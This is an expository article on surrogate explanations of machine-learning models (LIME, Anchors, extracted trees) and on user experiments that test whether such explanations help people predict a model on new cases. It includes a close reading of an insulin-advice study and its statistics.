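# User experiments on whether surrogate explanations help people predict a model on new cases

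## What a surrogate explanation is

A surrogate explanation describes a complicated machine-learning model through a simpler model that imitates it. Many of the automated systems that now help decide who gets a loan, a university place or a job interview combine too many small calculations for anyone to follow. The surrogate is short enough to read, and may be a list of weights, with one number for each feature of a case, or a few if-then rules. It is meant to help people predict what the original model will do.

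Since 2016, researchers have tested whether surrogate explanations help volunteers predict a model on new cases, mostly with small classifiers (models that sort cases into a few categories). For example, *Evaluating XAI* (explainable AI) by van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2020) compared explanations by rule with explanations by past example. Healthy volunteers imagined living with type 1 diabetes and used a system that advised on insulin doses. The paper defines understanding as knowing how the system will behave in a situation that is new to the user, and why.

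### The model and its imitation

The model to be explained, f, takes a case x, which is a set of feature values such as age, income or blood glucose, and returns either a label or a score that determines the label. If the user cannot follow its workings directly, f is a black-box model. Typical examples are neural networks and random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees. The surrogate g is a second, simpler model that a researcher fits to the outputs of f and shows to the user. To fit g, the researcher only needs to run f on chosen inputs and record the outputs, without access to the inside of f.

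Fidelity is the share of cases on which g gives the same output as f. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, write it for a surrogate tree T and a set of test cases as

fidelity = (number of test cases x with T(x) = f(x)) / (number of test cases).

This formula doesn't include the true answer. One of the black boxes in their paper, a random forest that predicts diabetes risk, reached an F1 score of only 0.24 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and misses). A tree that imitated this forest perfectly would reproduce all its mistakes. That is appropriate for a user who wants to predict f, because they need to know what the model will output even when it is wrong.

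Coverage is the share of cases to which a rule or explanation applies. A global surrogate imitates f over all cases, so it gives a prediction for every one. A local surrogate imitates f only in the neighbourhood of one case, so its coverage depends on how far that neighbourhood extends.

### Growing a tree from a model's outputs

In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1996), Craven and Shavlik turned neural networks into decision trees, which are charts of successive tests that end in a label. Their program, Trepan, first replaces the true labels in the training data with the network's own outputs. It then looks for the test that best separates cases the network labels differently, splits the data there, and repeats the search within each branch.

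An ordinary tree-learning program runs short of data as the tree branches. Trepan generates new cases that satisfy all the tests leading to a branch and runs the network on them, so that it has at least 1,000 cases for choosing each split. It next extends the branch where fidelity can improve most, which is one that many cases reach and where the tree and the network still often disagree. In the published experiments, it used at most 15 tests per tree to keep the trees readable.

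Across four data sets, the trees matched their networks on 85.7% to 95.9% of test cases. The lowest figure was for recognising stretches of DNA called promoters, and the highest was for votes in the US Congress. Someone who memorised the promoter tree and applied it without error would still mispredict the network on about one case in seven. Knowledge of f from another source might reduce those errors.

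Bastani and colleagues refined the sampling and checked how stable the result was. They extracted ten trees from the diabetes forest and compared them in pairs. Two trees had the same test at 52% of corresponding points when each split was based on 2,000 sampled cases, and at 67% when it was based on 20,000. With an older extraction method, the figures were 22% and 25%. So even with the better method, some of the thresholds a user might memorize result from random sampling rather than from the model.

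### Fitting weights around one case

The best-known local surrogate is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced. Their illustration is a model that predicts flu: LIME lists "sneeze" and "headache" as counting towards the prediction and "no fatigue" as counting against it, each with a weight. For a case x, LIME picks the surrogate

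ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g).

G is the family of permitted surrogates, which in their experiments means linear models. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. They set it to zero for explanations with up to K weights and to infinity for anything longer, so K is simply a cap on length. L measures how badly g imitates f near x:

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,  with  πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²).

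The sum runs over sampled variants z of the case x, and z′ is the same variant in a form people can read, such as a list of which words are present. D is a distance, so the factor πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets farther from x, at a rate set by the width σ, and distant samples have little effect on the sum. For a text, the program deletes random words from the original, runs f on each altered copy, selects the K words that matter most, and finds their weights by least squares.

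Ribeiro and colleagues note that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, and that if f is highly non-linear even close to x, no linear surrogate may be faithful there either. In *LEAFAGE*, Adhikari, Tax and colleagues (2019) scored LIME on test cases in a sphere around each explained case, on a scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is a perfect ranking. LIME scored between 99.5 and 100 when the black box was linear. On an artificial data set with two heavily overlapping classes, it scored 59.5 for a decision tree and 61.4 for a random forest. The spheres were wide enough to include cases from the opposite class, so some of the shortfall may come from test cases being far from the explained case rather than from a poor fit near it.

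### A worked example

Suppose f takes two features and returns the score f = x₁·x₂, with a positive score meaning "yes". A user asks about the case (2, 1), where the score is 2. Close to that point, f rises by 1 for each unit of x₁ and by 2 for each unit of x₂, which gives the linear surrogate

g = x₁ + 2·x₂ − 2.

A LIME-style weighted fit on the raw feature values would give the same formula if its samples were spread evenly around the case. The user then applies g to other cases.

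| Case | f | g | Label from f | Label from g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.2, 0.9) | 1.98 | 2.0 | yes | yes |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.25 | −0.5 | yes | no |
| (−2, −1) | 2 | −6 | yes | no |

In the first row, g matches f about as closely as an imitation can. In the last row, the user predicts "no" with some confidence and is wrong, although the explanation was accurate at the case LIME explained. The gap between f and g is exactly (x₁ − 2)·(x₂ − 1), which is negligible near that case and grows as both features move away from it. The user sees only g, and "x₁ + 2·x₂ − 2" doesn't show where it stops being accurate. The middle row shows that g becomes inaccurate well before the signs of the features flip.

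A global linear surrogate would not help the user. Over a square centred on zero, the linear model that fits f best is the constant 0, which gives every point the same score. A tree with two levels does far better. It splits on whether x₁ is positive, then on whether x₂ is, and predicts "yes" when the two results agree. The score f is zero on the axes, and the tree labels every point off them correctly.

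### Rules that state where they apply

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, set out to repair the missing boundary. An anchor is a rule A, a set of conditions that the explained case x meets, such that f almost always gives the same output whenever the conditions hold. Its precision is the share of such cases with the same output as x:

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), for cases z that meet A.

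Cases z come from a distribution D of variants of x. The method requires precision of at least a set level τ and, because it can only estimate precision by sampling, asks for this with probability at least 1 − δ. Among the rules that qualify it prefers the one with the widest coverage:

maximise cov(A)  subject to  P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where cov(A) is the probability that a case drawn from D meets the conditions. In the paper τ is 0.95 and δ is 0.05. The search starts from an empty rule and adds one condition at a time. It keeps the ten most promising candidates at each step and samples further cases until it can tell good rules from bad.

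For a model that judges the tone of film reviews, one anchor is "if 'not' and 'bad' both appear, the prediction is 'positive'". For the case (2, 1) in the worked example, "if x₁ > 0 and x₂ > 0, then yes" is an anchor with perfect precision, and it covers a quarter of the cases in a square centred on zero. It does not apply to (−2, −1), so a user who respects the conditions will make no prediction there, which is better than making a wrong one.

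The drawback of anchors is their narrow coverage. An anchor needs many conditions when a case is close to the line between two labels. For one man to whom a salary model gave a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the anchor had nine conditions, including his age band and country. Ribeiro and colleagues measured the trade-off between accuracy and coverage with simulated users on three tabular data sets and three kinds of model. A simulated user who applied one LIME explanation to every unseen case was right 65.7% to 81.0% of the time. One who applied a single anchor was right on 93.4% to 99.7% of the cases it covered, but it covered only 1.1% to 28.6% of cases.

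That comparison is a little unfair to LIME, since its user had to answer every case. The researchers therefore also simulated a more cautious user, who answered only when the weights gave a sufficiently extreme probability. They tuned the cut-off on the test data until precision equalled that of the anchors. This user covered more cases than the anchor user in five of the nine pairings, so the weights carried plenty of usable information. But they didn't indicate where to set the cut-off, and a real person could not have guessed it, because the right value varied from 67% to 91%. The researchers then tried both forms on 26 students.

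### Which explanations are surrogates

LIME's weights, anchors, extracted trees and linear models fitted to imitate f are all surrogates, though an anchor is a partial one because it gives an output only where its conditions hold. Past examples are not surrogates, because someone who sees two earlier patients and the advice each received has evidence about f but no second model to apply. The same is true of prototypes, which are typical cases of a class, and of saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image or text that most affected an output.

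The distinction between surrogate explanations and other kinds is less clear in the mathematics than in what users see. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) shows that eight popular methods, including LIME and several gradient methods behind saliency maps, all approximate f locally and differ only in the neighbourhood and the measure of error. In the worked example, the gradient of f at (2, 1) is (1, 2), which matches the weights in g. But a heat map displays such numbers as shades, and few people could compute a prediction from it. LEAFAGE is mixed in a different way, because it fits a local linear surrogate and uses the weights to choose which past examples to display.

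The form of an explanation also doesn't determine whether it is an approximation, since a rule or a list of weights can describe a model exactly. LIME recovers the coefficients of f when f is linear, and the two-level tree above reproduces the labels of x₁·x₂. Van der Waa and colleagues showed their volunteers rules that stated the advice system's actual decision boundary, so their experiment tests whether people learn from rules that have no approximation error.

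Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, wants developers to build models that are interpretable from the start, so that the rules or weights people see are the model itself. In a passage quoted in Páez's *Axe the X in XAI*, she also argues that an explanation with perfect fidelity would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. Páez accepts surrogates that are "true enough" for their users.

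### From the surrogate to the user's prediction

In theory, one local explanation sometimes teaches people nothing about the rest of f. In *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) start with all the models that f might be, given its output on one case, and remove those that would have produced a different explanation. They count the explanation as informative only if the remaining set is less complex than the original, meaning that its functions are less able to fit random labels. By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all one knows about f is that it is smooth, and an anchor is uninformative if f may be any decision tree.

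In the worked example, the product x₁·x₂ and the plane x₁ + 2·x₂ − 2 have the same value and the same gradient at (2, 1), so any gradient explanation of that case is the same for both. Yet at (−2, −1) the product is 2 and the plane is −6. Explanations become informative about other cases once the user also knows that f is simple, for instance that it is a shallow tree or that its slope changes little.

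Many models used in practice may well be simple over much of their range. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a first, shorter paper on anchors, found that two rules covered 65% of cases for a salary model and 81% for a model of hospital readmissions, both with high precision, although each model consisted of 400 trees. People also bring expectations about salaries or insulin, generalise from a few cases and forget thresholds, rather than reasoning from the set of all possible functions. A theorem cannot settle whether these habits lead to correct predictions, so the experiments test directly whether studying g improves a person's predictions of f on new cases.

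## How experiments measure understanding of a model

Before 2017, researchers usually called a model interpretable because it was useful in some application or belonged to a type considered readable, such as rule lists. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) objected that both approaches rely on "you'll know it when you see it". Among other remedies, they proposed two tests that ordinary people can take, and researchers have since used both widely. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and predicts the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, the person also sees the output and says what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

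Researchers also ask people to rate their own understanding or to name the feature that decided a case. These measures differ in how much they test transfer, which is the ability to correctly predict the model's output on new cases without seeing an explanation. They also differ in how well someone can score without having learned anything about the model.

### Rating one's own understanding

Perceived understanding is easy to measure, because researchers only have to ask people to rate how well they understand the model. But people can give a rating without applying what they learned to new cases, so someone who has learned nothing can give the top rating. Binary forced choice, another test on Doshi-Velez and Kim's list, has the same weakness, because people only have to pick the better of two explanations.

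Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, compared such ratings with what people could do. They suspected an illusion of explanatory depth, people's tendency to think they understand how something like a bicycle works until they have to explain it in detail. Their model was a random forest of 100 trees that predicted the risk of loan default from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 loan requests at a time, with values shaded red if they raised the predicted risk and blue if they lowered it. SHAP determined the shading. It is a method related to LIME that divides the difference between the model's output for a case and its average output among the features.

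Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online without one. The online group first saw predictions with no explanations. Everyone then explored the explanations for up to ten minutes, wrote 50 to 100 words about how the model worked, answered eight test questions without explanations, and finally saw their results. After each stage, they rated their understanding from 1 to 7. A rating of 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the features, and 7 meant knowing the effects of individual values and how they interact.

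| Mean rating after | With moderator | Online |
|---|---|---|
| seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering the test questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, the moderated group got 2.85 of the eight questions right and the online group 2.66. Six questions had five possible answers and two had three, so guessing would yield about 1.9 correct answers (6/5 + 2/3). Participants had therefore learned something. However, they rated their understanding above the middle of the scale and got only about a third of the answers right. Their ratings fell after they saw their results, but not after they took the test. Writing an explanation lowered the ratings of the moderated group, who spent longer on it, but made no significant difference in the online group.

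Part of the final drop is a sensible response to a poor score. The experiment also can't show that the explanations caused the overconfidence, since the online group already rated itself at 4.33 before seeing any, and nobody was tested at that point. Still, it is a good reason not to treat a high rating as evidence that someone can predict the model. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, likewise found no evidence that people predicted better with explanations they rated more highly.

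### Naming the decisive feature

An experiment can ask people to name the feature that decided a case and score their answers as right or wrong. Van der Waa and colleagues did this and also asked participants to predict the system's advice. But someone who picks at random from seven features, as in the loan model, is right one time in seven. Common sense improves the odds, since most people would try credit history before the number of dependents. And if the explanation shows a list of weights, the user can read off the largest.

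A correct answer also leaves most of the model unknown. A user may know that blood glucose decided an insulin dose without knowing the level at which the advice changes. In the worked example, where f = x₁·x₂, x₂ has the larger weight at (2, 1), but the user can't work out the label of any other case from that alone.

### Predicting with the explanation on screen

In forward simulation as Doshi-Velez and Kim defined it, users see an explanation of the model's output for a case and have to predict that output. Hase and Bansal point out that this explanation often reveals the answer. For example, LIME's display includes a predicted probability, so a user can score close to 100% by copying it, at least where the surrogate matches the model.

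The test is harder if the explanation leaves out the answer. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each curve was a random line with a small peak (class A) or valley (class B) added. A heat map highlighted where the peak or valley was, but didn't show which of the two it was. There was no real model, so the researchers knew exactly what a correct explanation would be, and participants had no outside knowledge to draw on.

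Participants practiced on 20 curves with feedback, then made predictions for 20 more without feedback, with the heat map still shown. Those with fully accurate heat maps averaged 69% correct, compared with 50% for guessing, though some did very well and others stayed near chance. Those whose heat maps overlapped the true region by only 70% averaged 54%, and none scored above 75%.

People can fail to use even a perfectly accurate explanation. A test with the explanation on screen can detect that failure, but not whether people remember what they read or can extend it to other cases.

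### Predicting a new case without an explanation

To measure transfer, researchers remove the explanations before the test. Even then, people may do well for reasons unrelated to the explanations. Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls against this. They asked 32 undergraduates to predict the outputs of neural networks that classified film reviews by tone and people by income.

In the experiments, participants saw explanations for one set of cases and were tested on another. Three earlier studies had used the same cases for both, so their participants could take the answers from the explanations.

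The researchers also measured how well people could predict the model before seeing any explanations. Each user studied 16 cases with the true label and the model's output, then predicted the model's output on 16 or 32 new cases. The user then studied the same 16 cases again with explanations and predicted the same new cases a second time. Before seeing explanations, users in this test averaged about 70%. Without that baseline, a final score of 70% would look like a success compared with 50% from guessing, even though the explanations had added nothing.

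Hase and Bansal slightly overstate their case when they attribute any improvement between the two rounds to the explanations alone. By the second round, users had also spent longer with the examples and had already seen the test cases. Practice could have raised the second score or tiredness lowered it, and no group did both rounds without explanations as a comparison. Comparisons between explanation methods are safer because every group had the same practice.

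Balancing the test cases keeps users from getting a high score just by knowing the true answers. The income model was right on 83.5% of cases, so a user who knew everyone's true income bracket and always gave it as the prediction would score 83.5% while knowing nothing about the model. Hase and Bansal therefore chose test cases so that each combination of true label and model output appeared equally often. With 32 cases, each of the four combinations appears eight times, and this user would match the model on only 16 cases, or 50%.

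| | Model: over $50,000 | Model: $50,000 or less |
|---|---|---|
| Truth: over $50,000 | 8 | 8 |
| Truth: $50,000 or less | 8 | 8 |

The user who always gives the true label now agrees with the model on 16 of the 32 cases, or 50%. A user who answers "over $50,000" every time also agrees with it on 16.

Most people know the truth only imperfectly. Let a be the share of test cases that the model gets right, and k the share for which the user guesses the true label correctly. With two possible labels, the user agrees with the model when both are right or both are wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated,

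score = k·a + (1 − k)·(1 − a).

For k = 0.8, this gives 70% when a is 0.835 and 50% when a is 0.5. In a balanced test, the score is 50% for any k.

But people and models often make the same mistakes. If a surgeon earns very little one year, the model and the user will probably both predict a high income, so the user matches the model without knowing anything about it. Balancing removes the advantage of knowing the truth but not the advantage of making the same predictions as the model, so a balanced test still needs a baseline. This remaining advantage may be one reason why users scored 70% before they saw an explanation.

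Balancing also makes the test less like ordinary use, because the model is wrong on half of the test cases instead of about one in six. Someone who correctly predicts the model on 90% of the cases it gets right and 30% of those it gets wrong would score 60% on a balanced test but about 80% in ordinary use. A balanced score is good for comparing explanations but a poor estimate of how often a user will predict the model correctly.

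Finally, Hase and Bansal made users answer every question. If users can skip questions, an explanation that applies to very few cases looks better than it is. For example, a rule might cover 10% of cases and let users predict 95% of those correctly. Its score is 95% if only the covered cases count, but 54.5% (0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 50%) if users have to guess the rest with 50% accuracy.

Forced-answer tests have a drawback too, because they give no credit to a user who holds back when an anchor's conditions aren't met. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), a study of the explanations that language models give for their own answers, counts only the cases that an explanation settles. Someone then has to decide which cases those are. Annotators disagreed, for example, on whether an explanation based on comparing lifespans settled the question "Can turtles outlive sharks?" when it didn't mention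 the lifespan of either animal. A simpler solution is to report accuracy and coverage separately, as Ribeiro and colleagues did for their simulated users.

### Predicting or making an edited case

In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version of counterfactual simulation, the user looks for a change that would produce a desired output. Hase and Bansal supplied the edit themselves and asked users to predict the new output, because this was easier to do on a large scale. One film review in their test read "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The edited version was "A teary film, simple in form but vibrant with devoid events". The model had classified the original as positive, and users had to predict how it would classify the edited version. The anchor for the original was the single word "bittersweet", which the edit removed, so the anchor no longer applied.

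A user who has learned nothing about the model can always answer that an edit to the input leaves the output the same. This strategy scores well if most edits are too small to change the output. Hase and Bansal chose their edits so that the output changed half of the time, which reduces the strategy's score to 50%.

When users make the edit themselves, they can succeed by changing far too much. Anyone could get a loan model to predict a low risk by making the applicant rich and giving them a spotless credit record. To learn whether users know where the model's output changes, the researcher has to limit the size of the edit or the features users can change.

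In Hase and Bansal's version of the test with edited cases, the explanation of the original case stays on screen, so users have less to remember than in the forward test, where some found it hard to retain what they had learned. But an edited case can expose a mistake that ordinary cases hide. Suppose a loan model uses only credit history, and applicants with poor credit histories also tend to have low incomes. A user who believes that the model uses income will still predict it correctly in many ordinary cases. If the researcher then raises one applicant's income and leaves the credit history alone, the user will expect the model's prediction to change, but it won't.

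Different explanations may also work best for the two kinds of simulation. In experiments with simulated users, *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) found that robust explanations, which change little between similar cases, were best for counterfactual simulation. For forward simulation, faithful explanations and short ones did equally well, but short ones did best under time pressure.

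### Prediction without knowing why

Simulation tests assume that people who understand a model can do something with that understanding. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, defend a version of this assumption. They propose to treat understanding of an AI system as a set of abilities, which they sort into six groups:

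- recognising what an output refers to
- assessing whether it is adequate
- predicting outputs
- intervening to change them
- explaining them
- designing such a system

On this account, forward simulation directly measures one form of understanding, the ability to predict, and asking people to make an edit measures another, the ability to intervene. The researcher does not have to infer a hidden mental state from the score.

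They argue for the account mostly on practical grounds. Philosophers, psychologists and educators already describe understanding through abilities, and experimenters can measure those abilities. Different people also need different abilities. In their example of a hiring system, a rejected applicant may need to assess whether the decision was fair, or to change her application so that she gets an interview next time. A careers consultant needs only to predict which firms would rank the applicant highly.

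Speith and colleagues consider the philosopher Krishnan's objection that abilities such as explaining a model or predicting its outputs are more plausibly a result of interpretability than what makes a model interpretable. Someone might understand a model but lack the words to explain it, while someone else might recite an explanation without grasping it or predict correctly by luck. Speith and colleagues reply that reciting is not explaining, and that researchers can rule out luck by testing people on a range of counterfactual cases. They grant that abilities may be only a fallible sign of understanding in a more demanding philosophical sense, but they want a concept that is useful for research and don't claim to have defined understanding itself.

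The objection about luck is easier to answer than the one about causal knowledge. A person can predict a model reliably without knowing why it behaves as it does, and Speith and colleagues accept that prediction does not necessarily require causal knowledge. The careers consultant may predict well just from having seen many applicants succeed and fail.

Baer and colleagues found signs of this gap when they asked participants, after the prediction test, which pattern the AI used. Of the 51 people with fully accurate heat maps, 14 named the peaks and valleys, 31 named something else, and six named no pattern. Across the experiment, some people predicted accurately but described the wrong pattern. They may have followed a wrong rule that often gave the same predictions as the right one, or used the right rule without being able to describe it.

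Van der Waa and colleagues define understanding to include knowing why the model behaves as it does, so by their definition a good forward-simulation score is only partial evidence of understanding. Edited cases give better evidence, because a user who relies on the wrong feature will predict wrongly when the researcher changes only that feature.

Low scores are also ambiguous. *Towards a Unified Framework for Evaluating Explanations* (2024) notes that simulation tests evaluate faithfulness and intelligibility together. A user may fail because the surrogate misdescribes the model or because the surrogate is hard to follow. Researchers can separate these causes by running the surrogate on the same test cases. If its predictions match the model's on 90% of the cases but the user's on only 60%, most of the user's errors come from not following the surrogate correctly.

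### Simulation tests and real decisions

People usually consult an AI system to help them make a decision, and predicting the system is at most a means to that end. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) used nearly the same explanations for a prediction task and a decision task. Participants saw 24 plates of food, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients. For half of the plates, the explanation was four photographs of similar plates, and for the other half it was a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised, neither of which is a surrogate.

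In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people gave their own answer. Of these, 65 had the AI's recommendation and an explanation, 19 had the recommendation alone, and 18 had no help.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting the AI: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Own decision when the AI was right: accuracy | 78% | 81% |
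| Own decision when the AI was wrong: accuracy | 63% | 48% |
| Own decision: trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |

People who predicted the AI's decisions trusted it more with the photographs, and 62% preferred that version. People who made their own decisions trusted the AI more with the ingredient lists, and 63% preferred those. But the ingredient lists made them less able to reject the AI's wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

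The researchers' explanation is that people avoid mental effort when they can. People must study the explanation to predict the AI, but when judging a plate of food they can skip it and accept the AI's recommendation. A smaller study gave this some support. Eight of 11 people who thought aloud while making their own decisions preferred the photographs, as most people in the prediction experiment had. Thinking aloud may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

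These results are stronger evidence against trust ratings than against simulation tests. The prediction experiment found no difference in accuracy between the two formats, and the decision experiment found one only where the AI was wrong. The prediction task was also weak by Hase and Bansal's standards, because participants could see both the explanation and the true fat content. Because the AI was right 75% of the time, a participant who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer would have scored about 75%, well above the actual average of 64%. The experiment does not show whether a balanced test of transfer would have predicted people's decisions better.

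Accurate decisions are not evidence of understanding either. Participants with explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's recommendation and 46% for those who had no help. Someone who knew nothing about the AI and followed every recommendation would have done about as well as the group with explanations.

### Software in place of volunteers

Tests on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have replaced the volunteers with software. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trains a program on cases paired with their explanations and tests it on further cases that also come with explanations, which corresponds to a person predicting with the explanation on screen. *ConSim* (2025) gives a large language model examples with the black box's outputs, then has it predict the outputs for different examples.

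Later studies also use Hase and Bansal's comparison with a baseline. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an edited question, then predicts the model's answer to the edited question once without an explanation and once with one. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) also uses two rounds and tests both people and language models as predictors.

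A language model is a questionable substitute for a person because it can keep every example in view, whereas a person forgets thresholds, and because it often already knows the correct answer. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) argues that such simulators can bypass the explanations. The baseline helps here, as it does with a user who always knows the true label. If the simulator predicts just as well before it receives the explanation, its score is no evidence that the explanation would help anyone.

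## Van der Waa et al. (2020): rules and examples in insulin advice

The insulin study by van der Waa and colleagues used three of these measures. In its first experiment, participants named the factor that decided a case, predicted the system's advice for new cases without an explanation, and rated their own understanding. A second experiment tested whether explanations helped people decide when to follow the advice. The paper appeared online in October 2020 and in the February 2021 issue of *Artificial Intelligence*.

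The researchers expected rules and examples to have opposite strengths. A rule gives the value at which the advice changes, so they thought it would teach people how the system works but do little to convince them that its advice was right. They expected past cases in which the advice turned out well to be more convincing, but users would have to work out where the advice changes. Few earlier studies had compared the two forms, and much of the existing research measured only which one people preferred.

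### An adviser with six rules

People with type 1 diabetes have to take insulin to regulate their blood glucose, and the right dose depends on circumstances such as exercise and sleep. Before a meal, the study's fictitious adviser recommended a higher or lower dose than usual, using fixed rules that the researchers had written. They based the adviser's nine factors on a Dutch handbook and an interview with a patient. Three of the factors had no effect on the advice.

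| Factor | Effect on dose | Threshold in Experiment I | Threshold in Experiment II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned alcohol | lower | more than 1 unit | same |
| Planned exercise | lower | more than 17 minutes | more than 20 minutes |
| Physical health | lower | diarrhoea and nausea | same |
| Hours slept | higher | fewer than 6 | same |
| Temperature | higher | above 26 °C | above 31 °C |
| Expected tension | higher | above 3 ("a little tense") | above 4 ("quite tense") |
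| Water drunk, planned caffeine, mood | none | – | – |

Each situation in the experiments gave values for three of the nine factors. Someone who memorised the six rules could therefore predict the adviser, at least when no two factors in a situation implied opposite advice.

The researchers recruited 45 different people for each experiment and divided them equally between rules, examples and no explanation. Participants were adults of widely varying age and education, and each received 20 euros. The researchers wanted people without diabetes because patients differ in what they know about the illness and some have misconceptions about it. Despite the instructions, sixteen participants had a close relative or friend with diabetes, and one had encountered it at work. The researchers kept them because they answered questions about diabetes no better than the other participants did.

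### From a learning trial to a test trial

This made-up learning trial follows the rules for Experiment I. The screen describes a patient who has slept five hours, has drunk three glasses of water and plans to drink no alcohol. The adviser recommends a higher dose than usual.

The rule group then reads that the adviser recommends a higher dose because the patient slept fewer than six hours, and that it would have recommended a lower dose if the patient had slept longer. The example group instead reads about one earlier day when the patient slept five and a half hours and a higher dose proved correct, and another when the patient slept seven hours and a lower dose proved correct. The control group sees only the situation and the advice.

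Both explanations are contrastive, meaning they explain why the adviser gave this advice instead of the alternative. The rule gives the boundary between the two pieces of advice, and the examples show a case on each side.

The participant then chooses a dose and moves on without learning whether it was right. There were 18 such trials in random order. The researchers deliberately did not tell participants what the learning trials were for or ask them to concentrate on the explanations, because people who know that an experiment is about explanations may study them harder than they would in ordinary use.

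Participants then completed thirty test trials, each describing a new situation without advice or an explanation. They first predicted the adviser's recommendation and then picked the factor that decided it. A trial might describe a temperature of 28 °C, a good mood and ten minutes of planned exercise, for which the correct answers are "higher" and "temperature". Someone who guesses will be right half the time on the advice and a third of the time on the factor.

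After the test, participants rated their understanding on eight items, each scored from 1 to 7. The items were about the system's output and did not mention explanations.

### What people learned in Experiment I

The table below gives p-values for the three measures. A p-value is the probability of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed if the explanations had no effect. The researchers counted p-values below .05 as significant.

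| | All three groups | Rules against none | Examples against none | Rules against examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the decisive factor | below .001 | below .001 | .796 | below .001 |
| Predicting the advice | .264 | – | – | – |
| Rating one's own understanding | .002 | .001 | .283 | .072 |

People who had seen rules were clearly better at naming the decisive factor. Examples did not detectably help with this, even though both past cases pointed to the same factor as the rule. The three groups did not differ significantly in how well they predicted new advice.

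The rule group also rated its own understanding higher than the control group did. In their discussion, the researchers say the rule group also felt it understood more than the example group did, but that difference was not significant.

Participants' ratings of their own understanding were almost unrelated to their performance. Across all participants, rated understanding had a correlation of −.007 with correct predictions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and .192 with naming the factor. Neither correlation was significant. Within the rule group, people who felt they understood more tended to predict worse (−.462), though with so few people this could easily be chance.

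In their abstract, van der Waa and colleagues report a "small positive effect on system understanding". This combines a large effect on naming the factor with an effect on prediction that may have been zero. The prediction test relates to the "how" in their definition of understanding, and the factor test to the "why".

### A statistic that appears twice

The figures for the prediction test contain an error. Van der Waa and colleagues report F = 14.816 and a partial η² of .414 both for naming the factor and for predicting the advice. F compares the variation between group averages with the variation within groups. Partial η² is the share of the variation in scores that group membership accounts for.

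With three groups of 15, both F and η² can be checked by hand:

p = (1 + F/21)⁻²¹,  η² = F/(F + 21).

An F of 14.816 gives an η² of .414 and a p-value of about .00001. That fits the result for naming the factor but cannot fit the prediction test, whose reported p-value is .264. A p-value of .264 would require an F of about 1.37 and an η² of about .06.

The p-value is probably correct, and the other two figures were probably copied from the line for factor naming. Two different measures would rarely give the same F to three decimal places. The researchers also treat the prediction result as non-significant throughout the paper, and their graph marks only factor naming as significant.

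The test that combines both measures also has a mismatch. The researchers report an F of 6.675 and a Wilks' lambda of .450 (lambda is the share of variation that the groups leave unexplained). With these group sizes, a lambda of .450 would give an F of about 10.1, and an F of 6.675 requires a lambda of about .57. Either value is highly significant, so the mismatch doesn't affect the conclusion that the groups differed in some way. But the paper's exact numbers call for caution, and only the raw data could confirm the correct ones.

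### How large an effect the experiment could detect

Even if .264 is right, it is weak evidence that the explanations had no effect. Researchers usually want an experiment to have at least an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. With three groups of 15, the smallest effect that meets this standard is an f of about 0.48, where

f² = η²/(1 − η²).

This corresponds to an η² of about .19. Psychologists usually count an f of 0.40 or more as large. If one group does better and the other two are equal, an f of 0.48 means the better group leads by about one standard deviation.

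To put this in terms of correct answers, suppose every participant has a 75% chance of predicting each test trial correctly. Over 30 trials, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points (√(0.75 × 0.25/30) = 0.079), and real differences between people would add to that. The experiment could therefore reliably detect a gain of perhaps 10 points, but would usually miss a gain of 5, even though many designers of explanations would be pleased with a gain that size.

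If the true η² were .06, as the corrected figures suggest, an experiment of this size would find a significant difference only about 30% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take about 50 people per group. But .06 is also close to what chance alone produces. With three groups of 15 and no real effect, chance differences between participants would give an η² of about .045 on average. The data are therefore about as consistent with no effect as with a moderate one.

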